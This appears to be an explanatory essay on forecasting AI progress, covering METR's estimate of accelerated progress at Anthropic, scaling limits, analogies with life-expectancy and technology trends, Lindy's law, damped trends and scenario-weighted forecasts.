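METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

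When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or it may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The result also depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump.

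METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This conflicts with the model Whitfill and colleagues use, in which progress can't speed up unless compute growth does. The guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain, and Lorica reports that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the finding that no bottleneck is close. The company described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

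If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each contributes half and compute growth doesn't change, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens the range to between two and three.
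2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is fixed, the speed-up in work has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up. The agreement is encouraging, but the second step relies on an assumed formula, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

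The third step also weakens the optimists' case. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, a one-off tenfold speed-up in research wouldn't keep progress at double its old pace. For that, AI would have to speed up research by more each year. Cotra thinks this may well happen, since better models make better research assistants, and argues that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

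In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback from AI progress to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In a simplified version of the argument, one unit of progress speeds up research enough to produce r further units, those produce r² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r). The process sustains itself when r reaches 1. Naam's estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, which adds only 11% to 25% to the original unit.

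Naam published this in September, before METR's assessment. One of his arguments, that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, now looks weaker, at least at Anthropic. His central estimate could still be right, because a doubled pace shows that AI helps research but not that the help is self-sustaining. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Even Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

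### The Stanford panel and three questions for any ceiling

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, from November 2026, attributes the main advances since 2021 to scaling and concludes that scaling is running into limits. According to Constantin, the 12 panellists think developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. They expect the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

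The panel names the drivers that it expects to take over from scaling, so its claim is narrower than the headline on Constantin's article, which says scaling is "running out of road" and sounds like a prediction that progress will slow. A forecaster can start judging this or any other argument for a ceiling by asking whether the limit applies to one driver of progress or to capability itself. A shortage of text limits one driver, and it limits capability only if nothing else can do the same job, or if a model such as the one by Whitfill and colleagues shows how strongly capability depends on that driver.

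The forecaster should also ask how much of the resource is left and when it will run out. If an argument gives numbers, readers can see when it is wrong, as with the 2022 text forecast, and its authors can correct it. "Compute costs too much" can't be tested this way unless someone adds a price and a date. Finally, the forecaster should check whether the argument allows for substitutes, including those already in use. The 2024 text forecast does, so it gives a range of dates.

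| Limit | Applies to | Amount and date | Substitutes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | One driver | 300 trillion tokens, 2026 to 2032 | Repeated passes, reinforcement learning, expert-made data |
| Electricity | Compute growth | Around 2030 at the present pace | Several sites, longer runs, more efficient chips |
| Chips and memory | Compute growth | Scarce already, no fixed maximum | Better chips, converted production lines |
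| Money | Compute growth | One company's research compute at 1% of world output by 2031 | Cheaper computing, higher revenue |
| Time to build and test | Compute growth and research | No firm date | Earlier starts, small-scale experiments |
| Checkable tasks | One driver, perhaps the result | No estimate of either | Language models as graders, rules written by experts |

The limits on money and electricity are the hardest to escape, because no invention lets a budget triple every year for decades. They make slower compute growth very likely by the early 2030s, but the effect on capability depends on how far better algorithms can compensate. The shortage of checkable tasks has the weakest numerical evidence, but it is the only limit in the table that might cap capability itself, since models may be unable to learn judgement from tasks with clear answers.

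## How far does the life-expectancy record apply to AI?

Record life expectancy and frontier AI capability both track the best performer, and both have kept rising because new drivers replaced older ones as they weakened. Some experts correctly saw that an older driver was weakening, but others concluded that life expectancy or AI capability itself would stop rising too. They were wrong about American life expectancy in the mid-1960s and about AI in late 2024.

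A forecaster can fairly use the life-expectancy record against any argument for a ceiling that rests only on one driver of progress fading. The record is much weaker evidence about how long AI progress will last, because AI trends are younger, faster and harder to measure.

### A trend of 160 years and a trend of seven

Oeppen and Vaupel had 160 years of data when they extended their line, whereas the time-horizon series begins with a model from 2019. For a trend whose causes are completely unknown, Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law, under which the trend is expected to continue for about as long as it has since its last change. In the simplest version, if the last change was a years ago, the chance of another within the next s years is s/(a + s). A seven-year-old trend then has a 2/9 (22%) chance of changing within two years.

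| Trend | Years since last change | Change within 2 years | Change within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record life expectancy in 2002, counted from 1840 | 162 | 1% | 6% |
| Record life expectancy in 2002, counted from 1960 | 42 | 5% | 19% |
| AI in 2026, counted from 2019 | 7 | 22% | 59% |
| AI in 2026, counted from the 2024 speed-up | 2.5 | 44% | 80% |

Record life expectancy began to rise about a third more slowly around 2009, seven years after Oeppen and Vaupel's forecast. Under Lindy's law, a change that soon was very unlikely if the trend is counted from 1840, but not so surprising if it is counted from 1960, when the latest segment began. The starting date matters just as much for AI, so forecasters who use Lindy's law still have to choose a base period. The law also doesn't indicate whether a trend will speed up or slow down when it changes, and the last change in AI was a speed-up.

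The two trends have also grown by very different amounts. Record life expectancy for women didn't quite double between 1840 and 2000. The best time horizon has doubled more than nine times since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, from 3.5 minutes to about 40 hours. Ten more years of Oeppen and Vaupel's line would add 2.4 years of life, or about 3%. Ten more years of doublings every 3.6 months would give a time horizon of about 200 million working years, which doesn't correspond to any real task. Extending the trend for a decade too long would therefore make a life-expectancy forecast wrong by a few years at most, but could make an AI forecast wrong by a factor of billions.

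### Inputs and feedback

Training compute has grown about 4.4-fold a year. No resource behind the rise in life expectancy can have grown at that rate for 160 years, so the life-expectancy record can't show what happens to a trend when its inputs stop growing that fast.

It is no guide to feedback either. People who live longer don't make medical research much faster, but a more capable AI model can help to build its successor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three links:

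1. More capable models do more research work.
2. More research work increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More research effort produces more capable models.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace made Davidson much more confident in the first link, but only slightly more confident in the other two. A doubling without a matching rise in compute counts against economists who thought extra research work would achieve little by itself. A shortage of compute could still slow research later, and some methods may work only in very large training runs. Davidson therefore expects AI to take over AI research much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating.

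The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks speeds up progress much. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it's unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) partly supports his view. OpenAI's researchers write more code and run more experiments with AI agents, but the company expects overall progress to rise less than the amount of code or the number of experiments.

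This objection applies only partly to METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based on the capability scores of finished models rather than on how much code staff wrote. The estimate still depends on those scores being a good measure of capability.

### A year of life and a point on a benchmark

Demographers have had to throw out bad data on life expectancy, such as New Zealand's, but they can measure the whole record since 1840 in the same unit, years. AI researchers keep having to replace their tests as models master them, and then have to join the old results to the new ones.

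Nguyen and Fithian contrast the time horizon with the Keeling Curve, a long record of a physical quantity, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on how well human working time predicts difficulty for AI. Working time predicts difficulty well on METR's software tasks, but earlier studies found that it predicted difficulty poorly for understanding videos and for a broad range of paid work. Nguyen and Fithian think it would be hard to add tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, and see no reason to assume that the present relationship between working time and difficulty would hold for them.

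Estimates of each model's ability that weren't converted to human time were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. This suggests that METR's chart tracks a consistent ability on these tasks, even if the hours on its axis shouldn't be taken literally.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics isn't 50% better at it than one who scores 4. Whether growth looks linear or exponential can therefore depend on the measure. Lewis found that each extra 6 percentage points on METR's whole task set corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, so the same results form a nearly straight line, with a bend in 2024, when plotted as raw scores, and an exponential when plotted as hours.

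Lewis suggests that AI time horizons grow exponentially because of the human times used to measure them. If a person's working time grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, then models that improve steadily will show exponentially growing time horizons. If capability were instead proportional to minutes, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would, oddly, be a bigger advance than all the AI progress before it, since METR put their time horizons at 293 and 719 minutes. On Lewis's reading, AI progress looks more like the steady rise in life expectancy, but the forecasts of when models will reach a given time horizon stay the same.

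The choice of tests may also explain some of the speed-up in 2024. In the Epoch index, each benchmark has a slope, α, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of earlier ones, and they concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the newest models are strongest. METR's task set combines a group of very short tasks with a group of longer ones, and scores started rising faster at about the point where models moved from the first group to the second. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The choice of tests could explain a single speed-up in 2024, but to explain a further one at Anthropic after October 2025, the tests would need to have changed again in the same direction.

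Epoch AI also cautions that skills outside programming and mathematics may not have improved as much. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover those two fields, where computers can check the answers. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

### Time horizons in real work

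In November 2026, Naam compared benchmark results with internal company data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) and Google's documentation for a Gemini model. At an 80% success rate, the models' Epoch index scores implied time horizons of more than six hours. Naam's numbers put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark-implied horizons were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

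Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Naam also records three objections:

- **The Epoch index may be the wrong measure to convert into time horizons.** The conversion is certainly rough, but a 33-fold gap is five doublings. At about 5 index points per doubling, the scores would have to be off by 25 points, more than the record rose in the past year.
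- **Anthropic may simply be far ahead.** This could explain why the best model anywhere had an implied horizon 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. It can't explain the 33-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's own models with themselves.
- **Some of the tasks may be impossible.** This could matter a great deal, because even a small share of impossible tasks makes an 80% success rate very hard to reach.

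Suppose 15% of the internal tasks were impossible. A model would then have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a typical slope (β = 0.6), its measured 80% horizon would be five times shorter than its horizon on the possible tasks. If 19% were impossible, it would be about 32 times shorter, a difference almost as large as the whole gap at OpenAI.

The 50% horizon is a better test, because it would shrink by a factor of only 1.7 if 19% of the tasks were impossible. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. That suggests an internal 50% horizon of very roughly three hours, compared with about 40 hours for the best public models on METR's tasks. Allowing for impossible tasks reduces this 13-fold gap to seven- or eightfold. Real research therefore seems much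 harder for AI models than benchmarks suggest, though the difference may be smaller than Naam's main figures imply.

An average also doesn't show how much results differ between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay each milestone by 18 months, at one doubling every 3.6 months. The benchmark trend would be misleading for longer if the gap kept growing, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. Four months is a short period, but nobody has a longer series from real work.

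Kinniment and colleagues tested judgement more directly in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show a weakness in the best public models, but a single round of tests can't show how fast it is disappearing.

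### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil (2025) argues in the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI already does with some success. For other tasks there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of current AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which were prominent abilities by 2025.

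Erdil prefers to start from the human brain, which proves that a system with its resources can do the work. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, or about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. The largest AI training runs passed that number around 2023, so the remaining requirement is an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ calculations, a limit Erdil takes from physics. AI developers had already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ calculations, and Erdil expected that to grow a thousandfold by 2030.

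If the number of calculations needed for human-level AI is equally likely to fall in any of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, the thousandfold increase covers 3 of them, for a chance of 16% to 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can search more cleverly than evolution did. The figure depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution needed only 10³⁵ calculations, the same method would give 33% to 60% before any adjustment.

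Demographers faced a milder version of this problem. A forecaster in 1950 who extended the mortality trend at each age would have expected little improvement among the very old. But demographers measured death rates at those ages every year, and life expectancy included them. No AI measure combines performance on every kind of work, and for some kinds, such as choosing a research direction, there is no data series yet that would show an improvement.

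### Was life expectancy picked because the trend won?

The life-expectancy record was chosen partly because the trend continued. Vaupel spent years collecting limits that life expectancy had passed, and nobody would repeat the story if the record had stopped at Louis Dublin's proposed limit of 64.75 years. Astral Codex Ten's solar and fertility examples also come from a list of wrongly predicted slowdowns, so a fairer comparison would include trends that stopped.

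The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed solar installations levelling off. The world installed about 17 gigawatts in 2010 and about 600 in 2024, so a forecast that installations would stay at their 2010 level would have been about 35 times too low for 2024. Solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024. If that share kept growing as fast as installations had, it would reach 100% around 2035, which is a rough outer limit on how long the trend could continue.

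For countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations kept predicting that the rates would soon level off, and its forecasts kept coming out too high. South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 births per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly. At the 2015–2023 pace of decline, it would have reached zero by 2034, so the fall had to slow within about a decade, but the arithmetic couldn't show when. Astral Codex Ten notes that rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

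The airspeed record rose from 1,822 km/h in 1956 to 3,331 km/h in 1965. Extending that line gives about 13,500 km/h for 2026, but the record has been about 3,530 km/h since 1976, so the forecast is almost 10,000 km/h too high. Astral Codex Ten argues that an engineer could have worked out the engines' maximum speed and that an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next technology. The economist's prediction would have been much harder, because a rocket plane dropped from a bomber had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. The economist would have had to foresee that governments would lose interest in a technology that worked.

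**Transistors.** In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, and it roughly did. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years by about 1980. Growth had come from larger chips, finer features and cleverer layouts, and he saw little left to gain from layouts. That forecast was also roughly right, a rare case of someone correctly predicting when a slowdown would come. John Hennessy and David Patterson later found that growth began to fall behind the two-year pace around 2000, and that by 2018 chips had about one-fifteenth as many transistors as that pace implied. From 1975 to 2018, the doubling time averaged about 2.4 years.

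| Series | Error of one forecast | Has the trend ended? | Could anyone have dated the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record life expectancy | Straight line, 1.8 years too high by 2019 | Slowed around 2009 | Roughly, from the ages at death |
| Solar installations | Level from 2010, 35 times too low by 2024 | Not by 2024 | Only an outer limit |
| Fertility | UN levelling-off, repeatedly too high | Perhaps in South Korea | Only an outer limit |
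| Airspeed record | Straight line, almost 10,000 km/h too high by 2026 | Stopped in 1976 | The engines' limit, but hardly the lack of a successor |
| Transistor density | Two-year doubling, 15 times too high by 2018 | Slowed from around 2000 | Moore dated the slowdown of the 1970s |

Forecasts of a slowdown failed repeatedly for life expectancy, solar power and fertility, while extending the trend eventually failed for life expectancy, airspeed and transistors. But we can't tell from these five cases how often each approach fails, because all five are famous, and people usually argue about when a trend will end only after it has lasted a long time. A fair comparison for AI would include every technology that had grown exponentially for about seven years, including little-remembered ones whose exponential growth stopped in the eighth. OpenAI's 2018 chart of training compute covered six years,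 and the growth rate it showed didn't last.

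## How should a forecaster combine a trend with a possible ceiling?

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between the line and the ceiling. Both can go into the same forecast as separate scenarios, each with its own probability. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose a measure with no upper limit.
2. Estimate the trend over several base periods.
3. Break the trend into its drivers.
4. Give each possible break a probability and a date, including breaks that would speed progress up.
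5. Backtest the method on old data.

### An open-ended measure

Scores on a capped test flatten as models approach the maximum, and an open-ended measure avoids this. For example, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 on MMLU, a capped test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models have clustered in the high 80s since.

A scale built from many tests also predicts other measures better than a single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues used their combined capability scores to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons and got an r² of 0.85. For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median r² was 0.62.

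### How errors grow with distance

The best evidence on how far to trust a technology trend comes from outside AI. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected the yearly costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer. For each past year, they calculated the average change in the logarithm of cost over the previous five years and extended that trend for up to 20 years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

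Their model treats each year's change as a steady trend plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, because a technology that has an unlucky year starts the next one from a worse position. The typical squared error therefore grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the length of the base period. The first term comes from future shocks, which no forecaster can avoid. The second comes from measuring the slope imperfectly, and a longer base period shrinks it. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's typical shock.

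| Years ahead | Base period of 5 years | Base period of 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

When a forecast reaches further ahead than its base period reaches back, most of the error comes from the estimated slope. Farmer and Lafond found that actual errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but were larger overall because good years tended to follow good years. Errors also kept falling as they lengthened the base period to 16 years, the longest they tested on a reasonable number of technologies. So for most of these technologies, an apparent change of pace was more often noise than a new trend.

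The test probably makes extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because they had not clearly improved over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, whose costs rose. A forecaster working at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

AI is also improving much faster than any technology in the sample, and the faster technologies had bigger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by a factor of about 2.3 in a typical year, and its typical shock was nearly as large as its trend. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold a year. The formula may have the same shape for AI, but forecasters can't assume the errors will be the same size.

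### Damped trends

Some forecasters expect a slowdown but can't say when it will come. A damped trend suits them. In the standard version, which Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie published in 1985, the forecast for h periods ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × trend,

with φ between 0 and 1. The smaller φ is, the faster the gains shrink.

Damping has a good record in general forecasting. The M3 competition, whose results Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon published in 2000, compared many methods on 3,003 series, mostly from business and economics. On average, the damped trend was more accurate than the equivalent method without damping. The organisers of the 2018 M4 competition used the average of three simple methods, including the damped trend, as a benchmark.

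But M3's yearly forecasts ran only six years ahead, and a rise in sales or output often reflects a temporary boom. The evidence on technology costs gives less reason for damping. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in undamped forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, but they had much less data. In AI, damping would have lowered the long-run trend's recent forecasts even further.

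The choice of φ matters a lot when growth is this fast. If a 16-hour time horizon doubles every four months, the undamped forecast after 24 months is 1,024 hours. If the number of doublings per year shrinks by 10% annually, starting in the first year (φ = 0.9), the forecast is about 560 hours. With a 20% annual reduction (φ = 0.8), it is about 320 hours.

The damping factor can also be read as the chance that a trend still under way continues for another year. Suppose that at the start of each year the trend has a 10% chance of stopping for good. The expected gain is then 90% of the full gain in the first year, 81% in the second and so on, which is exactly a damped trend with φ = 0.9. So a smooth damped curve can be the average of many paths that each rise in a straight line and then go flat, even though no single path looks like the curve. Someone who has to plan for one of those paths needs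 to see them separately.

### How long does an unexplained trend last?

A forecaster who splits a forecast into paths needs a probability for each possible break in the trend. When nobody can name the cause of a break in advance, the forecaster can use Lindy's law, under which a trend lasts about as long again as it already has. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised a version of this law in 1993.

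Gott's derivation assumes only that the forecaster encounters the trend at a random point in its life. If a seven-year-old trend will break within two years, it will last less than nine years in total, so more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The probability that a random point falls that late is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, reaches the same figure without the random moment. Suppose the trend has a constant risk k of breaking, and the forecaster considers every value of k from 0 to some maximum K equally likely. The chance of surviving to age t, averaged over all those values, is

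(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

When Kt is large, the chance that a trend lasts at least t years is close to 1/(Kt), so a trend that has lasted seven years has a (1/9)/(1/7) = 7/9 chance of reaching nine. On this account, a trend's survival tells the forecaster that its risk of ending was probably low all along, but that risk does not fall as the trend ages.

The 22% chance of a break is less certain than its derivations suggest. Ord points out that "about as long again" can refer to the median or the mean, and the 22% assumes the median. If the mean remaining life equals the trend's present age, the chance of surviving two more years is (7/9)², and the chance of a break rises to 40%. The same 40% follows if the risk grows in proportion to the trend's age. If the risk grows exponentially, the rule fails altogether, which is why it doesn't work for human lifespans. That exception could matter for AI,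 because spending that triples every year uses up the remaining room for growth exponentially.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) raises a more basic objection. Before you know how old something is, you can reasonably assume you are equally likely to be at any point in its life. Once you learn its age, your forecast has to depend on how long such things usually last. According to life tables, a seven-year-old child's chance of dying within two years is far lower than the 22% you would get by ignoring typical lifespans.

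Caves uses the example of the Chicago White Sox, who in 1996 had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that every team had the same chance each year gave 26%. They won in 2005, which proves little by itself, but the second method used knowledge about baseball. Caves concludes that the rule suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, describes the time scales of a new play, such as the wait for the first reviews and how long a producer will keep paying for a flop.

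AI progress also has time scales of this kind, including the time it takes to build power plants and the years until a training run costs a noticeable share of world output. Gott's rule is still a useful starting point for everything the forecaster can't list, but it is a weak one, since its 95% range for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

### Drivers and dated breaks

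To estimate the chance that a trend breaks for a known reason, a forecaster multiplies the chance that one of its drivers weakens by the chance that nothing makes up for it. Suppose there is a 40% chance that electricity holds back compute growth within two years and, if it does, a 30% chance that better algorithms fail to make up for it in that time. The chance that capability slows for this reason is then 12%. A forecaster who used the 40% figure instead would overstate the chance more than threefold, because that figure only covers the slowdown in compute growth.

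The 22% chance of a break from Lindy's law already covers every cause, so a forecaster shouldn't add it to the risks from named drivers. It works better as a check on their total. If the named risks add up to only 3% over two years, the forecaster is probably too confident that nothing else will break the trend. A total of 70% needs strong evidence, because forecasters in most fields have found it easier to list obstacles than to foresee ways around them.

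Breaking a trend into drivers may not improve the forecast of its slope. *How predictable is technological progress?* extrapolates costs over time, while a rival method links costs to cumulative production, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that they usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. The main benefit of studying drivers is that they can show when a trend breaks, as the ages at death did for Japanese life expectancy.

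### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The best AI model has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the forecast is for 24 months later. The forecaster assigns all of the 22% from Lindy's law to slowdowns, with 11% for a full stop and 11% for a slower pace, both beginning at month 12. The forecaster then assigns 13% to faster growth and the remaining 65% to the present trend.

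| Scenario | Probability | Doublings | Time horizon at month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stops at month 12 | 11% | 3 | 128 hours |
| Growth slows at month 12 to one doubling a year | 11% | 4 | 256 hours |
| Doubling every four months continues | 65% | 6 | 1,024 hours |
| Doubling every three months throughout | 13% | 8 | 4,096 hours |

A forecaster can find the median by adding up the probabilities from the lowest outcome until they pass 50%. The first two scenarios, the slowdowns, total 22%, and the third brings the total to 87%, so the median is 1,024 hours, exactly on the trend. The possible ceiling affects the lower tail, where the 10th percentile is 128 hours and the 20th is 256. The two slowdowns would need a combined probability of more than 50% to move the median below the trend.

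Averaging the four outcomes hides this. Their mean is about 1,240 hours, which is above the trend despite the slowdowns, because a few very large values dominate it. Averaging the doublings instead gives 5.7 doublings, or about 840 hours, and neither number matches any of the four scenarios.

The date of a break matters as much as its probability. The time horizon would end at about 45 hours if growth stopped at month 6, and at about 360 hours if it stopped at month 18. A forecaster who says only that progress will "hit a wall within two years" allows for both outcomes, which differ by a factor of eight.

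Each scenario also needs its own margin of error, because the starting point is uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise METR's time horizons by 28% to 47%. If horizons double every four months, that increase equals only about one and a half to two months of progress. An error in the slope would distort a two-year forecast much more.

### Why the base period can matter more than the ceiling

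Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives about 170 hours after 24 months, while the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 gives about 1,600. That ninefold gap is slightly larger than the eightfold gap between the trend and a complete stop at month 12. The stop has an 11% probability in the example and affects only the tail of the forecast, whereas choosing a different base period shifts the whole forecast.

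The same problem appears within a single set of measurements. The doubling times below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Base period | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | From 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 13-fold | 210 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 770 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold | 4,800 hours |

Even after the forecaster chooses a base period, the slope remains uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which implies between 23-fold and 113-fold growth over 24 months.

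Farmer and Lafond's results favour using the longest base period, on the assumption that the underlying pace doesn't change. The pace of AI progress seems to have increased in 2024, and forecasts from the long-run trend have since been much too low. A reasonable compromise is to fit the trend to data since the last break that appears in several measures, and to keep the older, slower pace as a scenario with its own probability.

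Two separate scenarios give a more honest forecast than splitting the difference between them, which Todd often did. With doubling times of 7 and 3.6 months, halfway on a logarithmic scale is about 530 hours after two years, which neither pace would produce. Separate scenarios are also easier to correct, since each new model is evidence for one and against the other. Todd moved away from the halfway approach by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts after that.

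### What a backtest can check

A backtest of this method should include starting dates just before a known break in the trend, because extrapolation is most likely to fail there. Ho and colleagues deliberately extended their capability line from September 2024, just as reasoning models were introduced, and it came out slightly too low over the following year. This suggests that missing one speed-up causes only a small error within a year, though the error grows after that.

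The AI record is too short for a backtest to check a forecaster's probabilities. Testing whether breaks rated at 11% happen 11% of the time would take dozens of trends, and AI has only a few overlapping ones with a single clear break. Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies for the same reason. A backtest on AI alone can show that a rule for choosing the slope is bad, but the forecaster still sets the weights by judgement.

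### Evidence that should move the weights

In the invented example, suppose a new leading model arrives at month 16 with a measured time horizon of 128 hours. The predicted horizon was 256 hours if the trend continued, 128 under a full stop, about 160 at the slower pace, and about 645 at the faster pace. How far the forecaster should shift the weights depends on the measurement's precision. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each scenario's prior probability by the probability of the measured result under that scenario, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

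| Scenario | Before | After, if the 95% interval is a factor of 2 each way | After, if it is a factor of 4 each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth stopped at month 12 | 11% | 38% | 18% |
| One doubling a year since month 12 | 11% | 31% | 17% |
| Doubling every four months | 65% | 31% | 64% |
| Doubling every three months | 13% | 0% | 1% |

With the precise measurement, one disappointing model is enough to make a slowdown the more likely explanation, but the imprecise one leaves the trend with almost all of its weight and mostly lowers the probability of the faster scenario. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, extending more than a factor of four above the estimate. So for now, forecasters should wait for several models in a row to fall below the trend, preferably on more than one measure, before giving a slowdown much more weight.

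Speed-ups call for the same caution. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs where the pace had not changed. Suppose a forecaster gives a doubling a 10% chance and the method then signals one. Even if the method never misses a real doubling, the probability rises only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate.

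Evidence about what drives AI progress can arrive before the capability trend changes. Sarma and colleagues rate computing power and capital investment among the most robust signals, and specific predicted dates among the least robust. Forecasters should give more weight to a slowdown if data centres are cancelled or revenue falls at the companies that pay for them. They should give more weight to faster growth if there is an independent finding that AI is speeding up AI research, such as the one METR reported for Anthropic.

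Sometimes the evidence fits none of the scenarios. Lifland and colleagues faced this in November 2026, when METR's report implied an acceleration that was very unlikely under their model. They kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining futures, the median date for AI that could replace a company's human researchers was February 2027. When they also required the futures to match a smaller acceleration in May 2026, the median moved later.

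Filtering is a sound way to update if the model is right. But a result to which the model assigned a very low probability is also evidence against the model, and the futures left after filtering come from the part its builders had the least reason to check. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations all gave later dates.

### Unequal costs of error

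Some people argue that forecasts should lean towards fast progress because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against this. If powerful AI arrives before the safeguards do, the harm could be severe, while early spending on evaluation and technical staff is useful on any timeline. But premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. Taken to extremes, the argument for preparing early could justify almost any precaution.

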